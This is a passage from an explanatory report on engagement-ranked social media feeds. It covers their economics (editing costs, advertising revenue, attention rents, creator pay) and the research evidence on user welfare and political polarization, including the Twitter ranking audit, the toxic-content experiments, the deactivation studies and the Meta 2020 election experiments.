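
On the German news site, the algorithm gained at most a few percent more clicks. That margin is too small to explain why the largest platforms gave up editors and chronological lists almost entirely. The cost of each method and the revenue a platform can earn from it explain more.

### The cost of one more choice

A front page costs little per reader because everyone sees the same one, but a personal feed has to be put together separately for each user. Suppose an editor spends ten seconds choosing each post in one person's daily feed of 100 posts. That takes about 17 minutes and costs $5.56 at $20 an hour. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, took in $161 billion from advertising in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's antitrust ruling in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms,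 Inc* (2025). More than 3 billion people use Facebook, so even if all that money had come from them, Meta would have earned about 15 cents per user per day. Editing each feed by hand would cost nearly 40 times as much.

Meta also spends billions on research and development, but ranking posts for one more user adds only a little computing to the bill.

The number of posts matters less than platforms sometimes suggest. People upload about 34 million videos to TikTok every day (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026, *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*). Watching each for 30 seconds would take about 35,000 people working eight-hour days and cost roughly $2 billion a year. A very large company could pay that, but as with Spotify's new tracks, its staff still wouldn't know which of TikTok's 170 million American users would want each video. There are too many posts for editors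 to build personal feeds by hand, but they could still pick one list for everyone from a small share of the posts.

None of this explains why platforms dropped chronological lists, because those lists are cheaper to run than ranked feeds and need no predictions. Platforms dropped them to earn more money.

### From News Feed to For You

Facebook launched News Feed in 2006 to show people posts from friends, family and the pages they followed (Fortune, 2016). By 2013, about 1,500 posts were typically eligible for a user's feed, and software scored them and showed the top 300. Facebook engineer Lars Backstrom defended the practice that year, writing that whenever the company tested chronological order instead, people read fewer stories and left fewer likes and comments (quoted in The Next Web, 2013).

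Facebook did employ something like a newsroom for one feature, Trending, which it launched in 2014 to list subjects that many people were suddenly posting about. In a letter to the US Senate's commerce committee, Facebook (2016) said that software flagged unusual jumps in posting and that contractors hired through the consultancy Accenture reviewed each topic. They rejected as many as half, either because they were duplicates or because there was no news behind them, as with "#lunch", which rises every day around noon. For the rest they wrote a headline and a short description, providing some of the explanation that recommender systems leave out.

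In May 2016 an online article, citing anonymous sources, alleged that these reviewers had suppressed conservative topics. Facebook told the senators that it had found no evidence of systematic bias and that reviewers had approved conservative and liberal topics at nearly identical rates, though it couldn't rule out isolated cases. On 26 August it dismissed the contractors and removed the written descriptions, leaving each topic's name and the number of people talking about it. A smaller group of staff still checked that each topic matched a real event.

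*Search FYI*, Facebook's announcement of the change, gives scale as the reason, saying the company would struggle to cover more topics and reach more people around the world if staff summarised every topic by hand. It also says that Facebook made the change sooner because of complaints, and that staff would "make fewer individual decisions about topics". Ingram (2016), in *Why Getting Rid of Human Editors Won’t Solve Facebook’s Bias Problem*, attributed the move partly to the row over bias. The change may also have helped Facebook when it faced senators, because nobody can easily say who is responsible for what software selects.

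In February 2016, Twitter began placing selected tweets above the chronological timeline, first for users who opted in and then for everyone who didn't opt out. Mediaweek reported that some users protested under the hashtag #RIPTwitter. Twitter said that people with the new feature tweeted and retweeted more, but keener users may have been more likely to turn it on. The Christian Science Monitor's *To keep the network growing, Twitter revamps people's timelines* reports that the company was in financial trouble and wanted to win over advertisers, who complained that their tweets got lost in chronological order.

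TikTok arrived in the United States in 2018 with a feed that didn't depend on whom users followed. Its For You page recommends videos from anyone, based on how the user has behaved, and it takes up more than 70% of the time people spend on the app. A feed of friends' posts runs out when friends stop posting, while TikTok could draw on every video it had. Meta copied the format as Reels, on Instagram in 2020 and on Facebook in 2021. The antitrust case brought out what had happened to friends' posts by January 2025:

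| American users | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time spent on friends' content | 17% | 7% |
| Fall in that share over two years | Almost a quarter | More than a third |
| Friends' original posts as a share of the feed | Under 15% | 5% |

Meta had a reason to stress these figures. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) argued that Meta monopolised a separate market for sharing with friends, and the less friends' posts mattered, the weaker that argument looked. But the data come from Meta's internal records of use, and the District Court accepted them and ruled for Meta in November 2025. The FTC filed notice of appeal in January 2026, and MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reported in October that the agency was still asking the appeals court to revive the case.

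### What an extra minute is worth

An advertising-funded feed's revenue from a user is roughly the number of posts she sees, times the share that are advertisements (the ad load), times the price of each advertisement. If she spends 40 minutes a day on an app and sees four posts a minute, and 20% of them are advertisements that sell for half a cent each, she sees 32 advertisements and the company earns 16 cents. If better ranking keeps her there for an hour, she sees 48 and the company earns 24 cents.

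Advertisements also reduce the time people spend on a site, but only slightly. When Facebook showed none to a small group of users, they spent 7% more time there. The company accepts this loss in exchange for all of its advertising income, and it shows more advertisements to users who it predicts will be less put off by them.

Reels didn't fit this arithmetic at first, because Meta showed fewer advertisements there. In the example, the company earns more from a user who stays for an hour instead of 40 minutes only if the ad load stays above 13.3%. According to the court, Meta understood that moving to Reels would reduce its revenue in the short term. It went ahead because TikTok was taking users' time, especially that of young adults, and Meta needs users in order to sell advertisements.

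Personal data raise a platform's income by improving its ranking and the targeting of advertisements. O'Reilly, Strauss and Mazzucato (2024), in *Algorithmic attention rents*, argue that a platform with more users collects more data, which improves its results and attracts more users. The German experiment suggests a limit, since extra data on one reader added little after about 50 visits and went out of date within days. A large platform's lasting advantage may therefore come less from the data it has stored than from people returning every day.

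### Did users choose it?

The rival explanation is that platforms rank because people prefer ranked feeds. The strongest evidence is Meta's trial of Reels, which the company gave to most Instagram users but not to a control group. Users with Reels spent almost 50% more time on the app and were about 5% less likely to stop using it. A similar test on Facebook gave similar results. When Australia proposed restricting engagement-driven feeds in September 2026, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, warned that without ranking the app would be less interesting and creators would lose reach (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram Chief warns against eliminating algorithms*).

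However, the trial tested a new supply of short videos, and the control group also had a ranked feed. It shows that people watch more when an app picks strangers' videos for them, but not that they would reject a chronological feed of accounts they follow. Backstrom's 2013 tests are more relevant to that question, but they measured reading, likes and comments, and more of these is not necessarily better for users.

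Facebook also showed some users 20% more posts from friends and others 20% fewer. Time on the site hardly changed in either group. The court took this as a sign that Meta wasn't holding back something people wanted. The result also implies that Meta could have shown people 20% more posts from friends without losing much of their time on the site.

Some of the change had little to do with ranking. The share of Americans with a smartphone rose from 35% in 2011 to 91% in 2024, and people moved their conversations with friends into group chats. They posted less in public, and their friend lists filled up with people they no longer knew. According to an internal Instagram presentation, the app was running out of friends' posts to show. Even a company with no interest in advertising would have had emptier feeds to fill. Cheaper mobile data also made video practical away from home.

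### Charging for places

In a purely chronological list, anyone can reach the top by posting again. Once a platform ranks posts, it decides who appears first, and it can sell that place or withhold it. O'Reilly and colleagues built their theory of attention rents on this power. In economics, a rent is income from controlling something scarce, beyond what a competitive market would pay. Here the scarce thing is users' attention, and they identify the rent by how far a platform's results depart from the best it could have shown.

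In their account, a platform grows by showing good results, and users learn to trust whatever comes first. A 2022 study found that the first three unpaid results on Google get more than 54% of clicks. When growth slows and users have few good alternatives, the platform puts paid or more profitable items in those top positions. Users get worse results, and suppliers have to pay for visibility they used to earn by being relevant.

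The best evidence comes from Amazon, whose search pages list some products both as ordinary results and as advertisements. O'Reilly and colleagues compared the two positions and found that an advertisement typically lifted a product 17 places. The three most-clicked advertised products cost about 17% more than the three most-clicked unpaid ones ($19.30 against $16.50). Three-quarters of Amazon's sellers now advertise, and *Amazon's Algorithmic Rents*, by the same researchers (Strauss, O'Reilly and Mazzucato), describes this as making visibility conditional on payment.

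They think feeds followed a similar path, moving from chronological order to ranking while adding more advertisements and making user controls harder to find. They have not measured rents in social media, which would be difficult. A shopper who searches for a kettle has told Amazon what she wants, so Amazon's unpaid ranking provides a standard for comparison. A feed ranked by predicted engagement has no such standard, because critics object to the unpaid ranking itself.

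The antitrust ruling counts against part of the theory. The FTC argued that Meta had made its apps worse by showing more ads. The court found that the ads had become more relevant, because a growing share of them led to a purchase or subscription, and that the apps had gained many features. It didn't believe users would prefer the versions from ten years earlier. But it accepted that the apps might still be worse than they would have been with more competition. The theory depends on that comparison, which nobody can observe directly.

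Users' small reaction to advertisements fits either account. They may not mind advertisements much, or they may have nowhere better to go.

### Paying creators in exposure

Platforms also use places in the feed to motivate creators. American creators will get about 59% of their 2026 social media income from sponsors and 24% from platforms, according to a forecast cited by Chen and colleagues. Sponsors pay for an audience, and the platform decides the size of each creator's audience.

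In Chen and colleagues' model, a platform divides viewers' attention between creators and advertisements. Watching anything costs a viewer some attention, and she stays as long as the videos she likes outweigh that cost and the advertisements. Creators work harder when more people watch. A small example shows the consequences. A creator's quality is his ability multiplied by his number of viewers, and each video or advertisement costs a viewer 1. Viewer A values each unit of quality at 3, and viewer B at only 0.4. For a creator with an ability of 1:

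| | Shown to A only | Shown to A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 1 | 2 |
| A's gain | 3 × 1 − 1 = 2 | 3 × 2 − 1 = 5 |
| B's gain | 0 | 0.4 × 2 − 1 = −0.2 |
| Advertisements the platform can add | 2 | 4.8 |

The platform does best by showing B a video that isn't worth her time, because her attention encourages the creator to improve it for A. Chen and colleagues call this an attention subsidy. B puts up with it because other videos in her feed are worth more to her. The example also produces what they call an attention cliff, where a tiny difference in the creator's ability decides whether he gets the whole audience or none. At an ability of 0.30, showing his video to both viewers is just worthwhile, while at 0.29 showing it to anyone loses money.

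By O'Reilly and colleagues' definition, B's bad recommendation could look like a rent, since she isn't seeing the best feed available to her. In the model, that recommendation rewards creators for making better videos, although the platform then captures the gain by showing more advertisements. When the platform doesn't know how highly each viewer values quality, or how able each creator is, it becomes more selective, and some niche subjects may disappear. When advertising becomes more profitable, the platform pays top creators in money instead of showing their work to uninterested people, so recommendations become more relevant. Chen and colleagues derive these predictions from a model of a platform with no rivals and don't test them on data.

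If feeds reward creators this unevenly, incomes should be uneven too. In *"Rich-Get-Richer"?*, Strauss, Yang and Mazzucato (2026) looked for evidence on Patreon, where fans pay creators a monthly subscription. Patreon does little to help people discover creators, so most creators bring their audience from elsewhere. The researchers took earnings data for March 2018, 2021 and 2024 and grouped creators who used only one outside platform.

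High earnings followed a power law, in which a few people earn far more than the rest. Its exponent, α, is lower when earnings are more concentrated. Among creators who earn at least a given high amount, the share who earn at least ten times that amount is 10 to the power of −(α − 1). For creators with Instagram accounts, α fell from about 2.1 in 2021 to 1.84 in 2024, which raises that share from about one in 13 to one in seven. Earnings also became more concentrated among creators from YouTube, Twitch and Facebook. Creators from YouTube earned a median of $47 a month and an average of $250.

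Strauss and colleagues call recommendation algorithms only a plausible cause. Earnings depend on how much attention a creator gets, how many viewers become subscribers, and how much each subscriber pays, but the data show only the product of the three. If famous creators are better at turning viewers into subscribers, incomes would become more unequal even if no feed changed. Different people may also have joined Patreon between the three dates. Many of the highest earners hide their income, so the researchers had to estimate it, and errors in those estimates matter most for the top earners they were studying.

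Creators with no outside social media account had some of the least concentrated earnings, as one would expect if feeds widen gaps in earnings. But their median was $57 a month, compared with an average of $278, so a large part of the inequality arises without a feed.

### What publishers lost

Publishers depend on feeds for reach (how many people see their posts) and referrals (how many click through to their sites). Ranking affected reach almost immediately. In February 2016 Transport for London said that Twitter's new timeline had made it harder to deliver live travel updates reliably to its followers. Fortune (2016) reported that the agency would post fewer minor alerts in response. A notice about a delayed train is useless an hour later, and it may get few likes even when useful.

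Referrals held up for longer and then fell steeply. The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism reported in January 2025, using data from the analytics firm Chartbeat, that Facebook's traffic to news sites had fallen by about two-thirds in two years and X's by about half. Those figures don't separate the causes of the fall. Users were moving to video, which seldom sends people to news sites, and the platforms were changing how they treated news, including X's demotion of traditional media. Search has also become a less dependable source of traffic, now that AI answers can replace the click.

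A platform that earns money from users' time has little reason to send them elsewhere. X's August 2026 code gave a predicted reply 25 times the weight of a predicted click on an outside link. The reporter's link to her water story would therefore rank higher if it started an argument on X than if it got people to read the article.

The loss in advertising revenue can be modest. The German site earned about 0.4 cents per click. At that rate, a publisher that lost a million one-page visits a month would lose about $4,000 a month. Lost subscriptions could cost much more, because someone who never visits can't become a regular reader. The lost visits had also come from a ranked feed, and Facebook had not promised to keep sending them.

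## Do engagement-ranked feeds give users what they value?

People read, watch and react more when software ranks their feed. This is good for them if they stay because each item is worth more than whatever else they would be doing, but it may not be if they stay because the next item appears before they have thought about leaving. Clicks and watch time look the same in both cases, so researchers have also asked people about individual posts, hidden some posts, and paid people to give up the apps.

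### A model of scrolling too long

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a user as two selves. The reflective self decides whether to open the app and wants to leave once the user has had enough. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. If that item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one before the reflective self can stop. The paper treats the reflective self's wishes as what the user really wants.

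They compare this to a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl may make things worse. If the guest had emptied a bowl of salad, refilling it would probably be fine.

During the first part of a visit to the app, the user wants more on reflection. During the second, she has had enough, but impulse keeps her there until an item fails to hook her. If each item hooks her with probability p, she views one unwanted item with probability p, a second with probability p × p, and so on, for an average of p/(1 − p) unwanted items. That average is 1 when p is 0.5, 4 when p is 0.8 and 9 when p is 0.9.

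Suppose a user wants five items on average. Each wanted item is worth 3 to her, an unwanted item is worth nothing, and the time that any item takes would be worth 1 to her elsewhere. She gains 2 on each wanted item and loses 1 on each unwanted one:

| Chance that an item hooks her | Unwanted items | Length of visit | Net value to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
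| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 0, because she stays away | 0 |

The company can see how long a user's visit lasts but not its value to her. As the company makes the feed harder to put down, her visits get longer until she suddenly stops coming. Kleinberg and colleagues think this may explain why people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users. They also prove that if a feed changes only in how hard it is to put down, the version with the longest visits gives the user a net value of exactly zero. In the example, this happens at 15 items.

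A longer visit can also mean a better feed. If nothing hooked the user but she wanted nine items instead of five, her visit would again last nine items, but it would be worth 18 to her instead of 6. A company that knows only how long visits last can't tell these two cases apart.

Engagement is a good guide to what users value when no content is very hard to put down and all of it has about the same value. It can mislead even if users have perfect self-control, because a series of ten instructional videos keeps people watching longer than one short video that would have taught them the same thing. Making a feed harder to put down isn't always bad for users. If gripping posts are also better posts, the best feed for a user may sometimes hook her.

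A company could find out which kind of feed it has by asking people how satisfied they were after visits of different lengths. In the model, satisfaction eventually falls as visits get longer if items are more likely to hook the user than to leave her wanting more, and eventually rises if the reverse is true. This would take far fewer answers than using surveys to rank every post.

Some of the model's premises are debatable. Someone who says she would rather have watched a documentary may be describing the person she would like to be, and the hour of silly videos may have done her good. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that the user knows how much longer than planned she tends to stay, and that she stays away if the visit isn't worth it. Someone who underestimates how long she will stay could keep opening an app that leaves her worse off. They also assume that the company wants its users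 to be happy and merely misreads their behaviour, but a company that sells advertising has another reason to prefer longer visits.

### What Twitter's ranking picked

Twitter's tests had found that people spent more time on the site with a ranked timeline than with a chronological one. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues investigated whether users wanted what the ranking showed them.

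In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their ranked timelines. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, with the two lists mixed in random order. For each tweet, they said what emotions the author expressed, what they felt themselves, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. For political tweets, they also said whether the author was hostile to the other side and how the tweet made them feel about each side.

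These are the differences between the ranked tweets and the chronological ones, in standard deviations:

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 | – |
| Hostility to the other side | – | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side | – | −0.17 |
| Reader wanted to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

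Among political tweets, 62% of those in the engagement-ranked feed expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. The researchers got similar results when the language model GPT-4 judged the tweets instead of readers, which makes it less likely that readers had misjudged the tone.

Users liked the ranked tweets slightly better overall than the tweets they would have seen in date order, but they liked the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones. They probably liked the ranked nonpolitical tweets a little more, since the overall average rose. The study's hypothesis was that ranking would make people happier and less angry, because companies choose rankings that bring users back. Instead, readers felt more of every emotion the study measured, including anger.

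This design controls for which accounts people follow. If a user follows angry accounts, her chronological list will contain angry tweets too, so only the extra anger in her ranked feed is attributed to the ranking. The control is imperfect because Twitter's recommendations had also influenced which accounts people followed.

Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the tweets each user had rated. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she did not want to see them, and kept the ten that scored highest. These tweets were happier, less angry and less partisan than the ones Twitter's ranking chose, and fewer were hostile.

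Almost all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, and the timeline also showed fewer tweets from the other side. The feed was therefore more pleasant and agreed with the reader more often. Breaking ties between equally rated tweets in favour of non-hostile ones greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more tweets from their own side.

The third timeline had only about 20 tweets to choose from, and Twitter's ranking had picked half of them. A platform with thousands of candidates might have found civil posts from the other side that people would have welcomed. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users, and participants rated every tweet, including ones they would normally have scrolled past. X has since rebuilt its ranking, so the audit is good evidence about the 2023 feed but not about today's.

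### Hiding the toxic posts

If hostile posts keep people on an app, hiding those posts should shorten visits. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, tested this on 742 people who used Facebook, Twitter and YouTube on their computers. Participants installed a browser extension that scored each post and comment by the share of people likely to find it toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. For a randomly chosen group, the extension hid everything that scored above 0.3 for six weeks. This removed 7% of what they would have seen and lowered the average toxicity of the rest by 73%, compared with the control group.

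People in this group spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, a fall of 9.2%. They saw 27% fewer advertisements there and 6% fewer on Twitter. At the prices given in the study, Facebook would have lost about 65 cents in advertising revenue per user over the six weeks. The effects were smaller on Twitter and smallest on YouTube.

The time shifted to other websites, mainly social media such as Reddit. People spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 related sites where the extension hid nothing. Their own posts became 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter. A platform that hides toxic content may therefore lose some of its users' time to competitors while making their posts less toxic.

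The fall in time spent could mean that people valued the hostile posts, or that they could not look away from them. To find out, the researchers ran a second experiment with 4,120 people. Participants who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, although this earned them nothing and took up their time. The researchers also asked how much money people would want for reading similar posts in a later task. People seemed to want more money to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one. Profanity made no difference to the amount, and people found the profane post more entertaining than its milder version.

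This is only weak evidence that people click on things that make them worse off. The result on hateful posts was merely suggestive, and the abstract of the paper's May 2026 revision reports the effect on curiosity but no longer includes a claim about welfare.

*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment that used a similar extension on Facebook, X and Reddit, once during the 2024 American election campaign and once in the summer of 2025. Nearly 8% of the posts and comments that the control group saw were toxic, compared with almost none in the treated group. Surprisingly, after six weeks the treated group had more symptoms of anxiety and depression, by 0.15 standard deviations on two standard clinical questionnaires. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points.

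Some of the control group had a matching share of posts hidden at random. Their mental health didn't worsen, so gaps in the feed don't seem to be the cause. The treated group also reported feeling 0.34 standard deviations lonelier. The harm was concentrated on Facebook and X, where people see posts from people they know or follow, and was almost absent on Reddit, where they follow topics. It was also larger for people who saw a higher share of posts from ordinary accounts rather than celebrities and organisations.

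The researchers suggest that hostile posts carry social information. A resident who sees a friend's angry post about the water utility learns that her friend cares about the issue and that others are upset too. If the feed hides the post, she also sees less of her friend. Most of the hostile political posts with a clear leaning came from the reader's own side, so people with strong political loyalties may also have felt more alone in their opinions when those posts were hidden.

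The main estimate has a margin of error of about 0.10 on either side, so the true harm could be quite small. The analysis covers 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled, although dropout was no more common in one group than the other. Only the second wave answered the loneliness questions at the right time, and adding the first wave's later answers lowers the estimated effect on loneliness to 0.21. The effect of hiding one post in thirteen also seems oddly large, since other experiments have found that quitting Facebook entirely improves mood by less than 0.10 standard deviations. Quitting may remove several harms and benefits at once, the questionnaires may differ, or this estimate may be too high, so the experiment needs repeating.

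If the result holds up, the chips comparison doesn't fit toxic posts well. In the earlier experiment people spent less time on a cleaner feed, and in the later one they felt worse with it. The time they had spent on hostile posts may have reflected something they valued, such as keeping up with people they knew. The experiment doesn't measure harm to the people whom toxic posts attack, and the researchers say their finding is no reason to give up moderation.

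### Paying people to quit

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) studied the effect of giving up the whole app. Randomly chosen people deactivated Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections, and their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations.

In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on a far larger scale before the 2020 presidential election. The study covered 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who had used the app for at least 15 minutes a day. A randomly chosen 27% could earn $150 by staying off the app for six weeks, and the rest could earn $25 by staying off for only the first week. Before and after, everyone reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

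Quitting Facebook improved the combined score by 0.060 standard deviations and quitting Instagram by 0.041. The Facebook result would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 52nd percentile. Averaged across both apps and all three questions, the change is equivalent to 3.8% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The Instagram result could be chance, because it falls short of the researchers' threshold after adjusting for the 61 outcomes they tested.

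The averages may hide larger effects in some groups. Women aged 18 to 24 gained 0.111 from quitting Instagram, while the gain from quitting Facebook came mostly from people over 35. The researchers hadn't planned these comparisons in advance, and testing enough subgroups will usually turn up an apparent effect by chance, but the result for young women matches a worry many people already had.

People who quit spent most of the freed time on other apps. Those who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it, but their total time on phone apps fell by only 9 minutes. Those who left Instagram spent 20 fewer minutes a day on it, but about as long on their phones as before. The experiment therefore compares Instagram with other apps such as TikTok and YouTube, and gives little evidence about the effects of less screen time.

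Only people who agreed to quit the apps for $25 a week could take part in the study, so it excluded those who valued the apps most. Less than 1% of the people Meta invited finished the experiment. Meta's staff worked on the study, but the unpaid academics had the final say over its analysis and text.

An hour at the end of a long session may be worth much less to a user than the app as a whole. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song measured something close to this by paying people $2.50 for each hour by which they reduced their social media use. People cut 56 minutes a day, according to Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues' account of the study. On those figures, most of that time was worth less than $2.50 an hour to them. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song link persistent use to problems with self-control, which fits the model of the two selves. Some participants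 may have already wanted to cut down and welcomed a reason to do so.

### An app people use because others do

Economists who measure consumer surplus usually reach much more favorable conclusions. Erik Brynjolfsson and his co-authors asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up various free online services, and estimated from the answers that these services are worth large sums to their users.

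Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) found a flaw in this method in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. Researchers usually ask people how much they would need to be paid to leave an app while everyone else stays. The answers include the harm of being left out, which the app itself creates. In experiments with college students, where the answers had real financial consequences, the usual method gave TikTok and Instagram a positive value. The value turned negative when the researchers also counted the harm to people who don't use the apps.

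They call this a product market trap, in which active users would prefer that the product didn't exist. An invented example shows how it works. Suppose a student puts these values on a month in three situations:

| Situation | Value of her month |
|---|---|
| She uses the app and so do her classmates | £10 |
| She leaves but her classmates stay | −£20 |
| Nobody uses the app | £15 |

A student might need £30 to quit the app on her own, so the usual method would record a surplus of £30. Yet she could be £5 better off if the app disappeared. No student can get that gain by quitting alone, and each new user makes non-users slightly worse off.

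The experiments cover two apps and only college students. These students live among people their own age who use the same apps, so being left out may hurt them more than it would hurt a 50-year-old who uses Facebook to follow a gardening group. Bursztyn and colleagues have since made the case to policymakers in a June 2026 brief for the Hamilton Project at Brookings, *Product market traps in social media*.

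### How the results can all be true

The surplus estimates, the deactivation experiments and the two-selves model address different questions, so they are compatible even though they look contradictory. The student in the example could demand £30 to quit the app, waste the last half hour of every evening on it, feel slightly better during a month away, and wish that nobody had it.

In the model of the two selves, a user can waste time on a feed and still get a surplus from it. At a hooking chance of 0.8, four of the nine items in a visit are unwanted, but the visit is still worth 6 to the user, so she would have to be paid to give it up. She would be better off by 4 if she could stop on time. A company that reports a large surplus and a user who complains of wasted hours may therefore both be right.

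Mood is also only part of what people value. A student who leaves Instagram may sleep better and feel less anxious, but miss two parties and the news that a friend is moving away. Questions about how often she felt happy would capture some of that loss. The payment she would require to leave would reflect all the losses she can foresee. But she may predict badly, for example by remembering the parties and forgetting the evenings of scrolling.

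The studies also cover different people. Consumer surplus surveys can include users who would want hundreds of pounds to leave a platform, while the 2020 deactivation experiment excluded anyone who wouldn't deactivate their account for $25 a week.

### Harm from ranking and harm from social media

None of the deactivation experiments can show whether ranking is to blame, because people who quit lose the ranked feed, their friends' posts and the chance to post all at once. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin found that Facebook's arrival at American colleges from 2004 worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, even though, as Allcott and colleagues point out, the site had no news feed during that period. Students could still compare their lives with their classmates' by looking at profiles.

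Mandile (2025), in *The Dark Side of Social Media*, comes closer to isolating the effect of ranking. She used a Dutch survey of the same people over time to compare those who had Instagram accounts with those who used other social media, before and after Instagram switched to an algorithmic feed in 2016. Mental health worsened among teenagers on Instagram after the switch. Mandile found no sign that teenagers had just become more willing to report problems, and her evidence suggests that the ranking favoured posts that made them compare themselves unfavourably with others.

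These teenagers were not randomly assigned to Instagram, though, and the app changed in other ways that year. In August 2016, for example, it introduced Stories, photos and videos that disappear after a day. A comparison between Instagram and other apps can't separate the effects of such changes from the effect of the ranking.

Lined up by what each one changed, the studies look like this:

| Study | What changed | What happened to users |
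|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | Ranked tweets instead of the newest | Liked them slightly more overall, political ones less |
| Mandile | Instagram's feed became algorithmic | Teenagers' mental health worsened |
| Toxic posts, 2024–25 | Hostile posts disappeared, ranking stayed | Mental health worsened |
| Deactivation, 2020 | The whole app disappeared | Mood improved slightly |
| Braghieri, Levy and Makarin | Facebook arrived, without a news feed | Students' mental health worsened |

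Only the first two studies concern ranking itself. One measured reactions to about 20 tweets on a single occasion, and the other did not use random assignment. The evidence that ranking makes people unhappy is therefore weaker than the evidence that social media as a whole does, and the overall effect of social media is small on average.

The trap that Bursztyn and colleagues describe would also persist if the ranking changed. A student whose classmates all use Instagram would feel left out without it even if its feed were chronological. Ranking might make the trap stronger or weaker, depending on how much it shows people of their friends.

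Ranking seems most likely to matter by keeping users on a feed longer than they would choose on reflection. A chronological feed of followed accounts gives users a chance to reconsider and leave once they have seen the new posts. A feed that draws on strangers' posts has no such end, and software that learns from watch time will favour items that are hard to put down, whether or not anyone intends it to. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest inserting breaks into the feed. In their model, breaks help most where the content is hardest to put down and make little difference elsewhere.

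An experiment could test whether engagement-ranked feeds give users what they value by changing only the order of posts for several months and asking people about their mood and the time they regretted spending on the app. Meta gave randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed before the 2020 US election, but the researchers mainly studied its effects on political attitudes and behaviour.

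## What have engagement-ranked feeds cost public life?

Critics say ranked feeds make their readers more extreme, more hostile to opponents and worse informed. They also say the feeds change what there is to read, by rewarding angry posts and pushing news outlets out of view. Researchers have tested the first claim in several good field experiments, but the second is harder to test.

### Turning ranking off

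During the 2020 American election campaign, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default ranked feeds to chronological ones for three months (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*).

Those users spent much less time on both apps. According to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), the share of Facebook posts they saw from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while the share of uncivil posts fell by almost half. Posts from sources that shared the user's politics fell from 53.7% of the feed to 48.1%.

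The chronological group did not differ detectably from the control group in how much it disliked the other party, how much it disagreed with that party on issues, or how much it knew about politics. The samples were large enough to detect a change in affective polarization of about 0.03 standard deviations. That is roughly one year's worth of the rise in the United States, where affective polarization has increased by about 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years.

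Other experiments from the same project had similar results. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that cutting posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users had no measurable effect on eight attitudes. Guess and colleagues also removed all reshared posts from some users' feeds. Iyer reports that this didn't change polarization either, though it may have left people knowing less about the news.

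The academics controlled what they published. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, thought the studies were rigorous but concluded that Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the academics' independence.

Meta changed the ranked feed while the experiment was running. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that the company made 63 emergency changes around the election, some of them to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had found that untrustworthy posts made up a 41% smaller share of the ranked feed than of the chronological one. Using separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% while the changes were in place. If the emergency changes caused that whole drop and it applied throughout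 the experiment, the gap under ordinary ranking would have been nearer 22%.

That is a rough upper limit on the correction, because the experiment began almost six weeks before election day and the two studies measure untrustworthy content differently. But it does mean the experiment compared chronological feeds with an unusually careful version of Facebook's ranking, so it may have missed some harm the ordinary version causes.

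### Turning it on

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran a similar experiment without a platform's help. In 2023, X let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, so the researchers could pay people to use the feed they were assigned. They recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, and 4,965 completed the study, which ran for about seven weeks that summer.

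About three-quarters of the participants had been using the ranked feed, X's default. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one feed or the other and analysed the results separately for people who had started on each feed, so they could measure the effects of turning ranking on and of turning it off.

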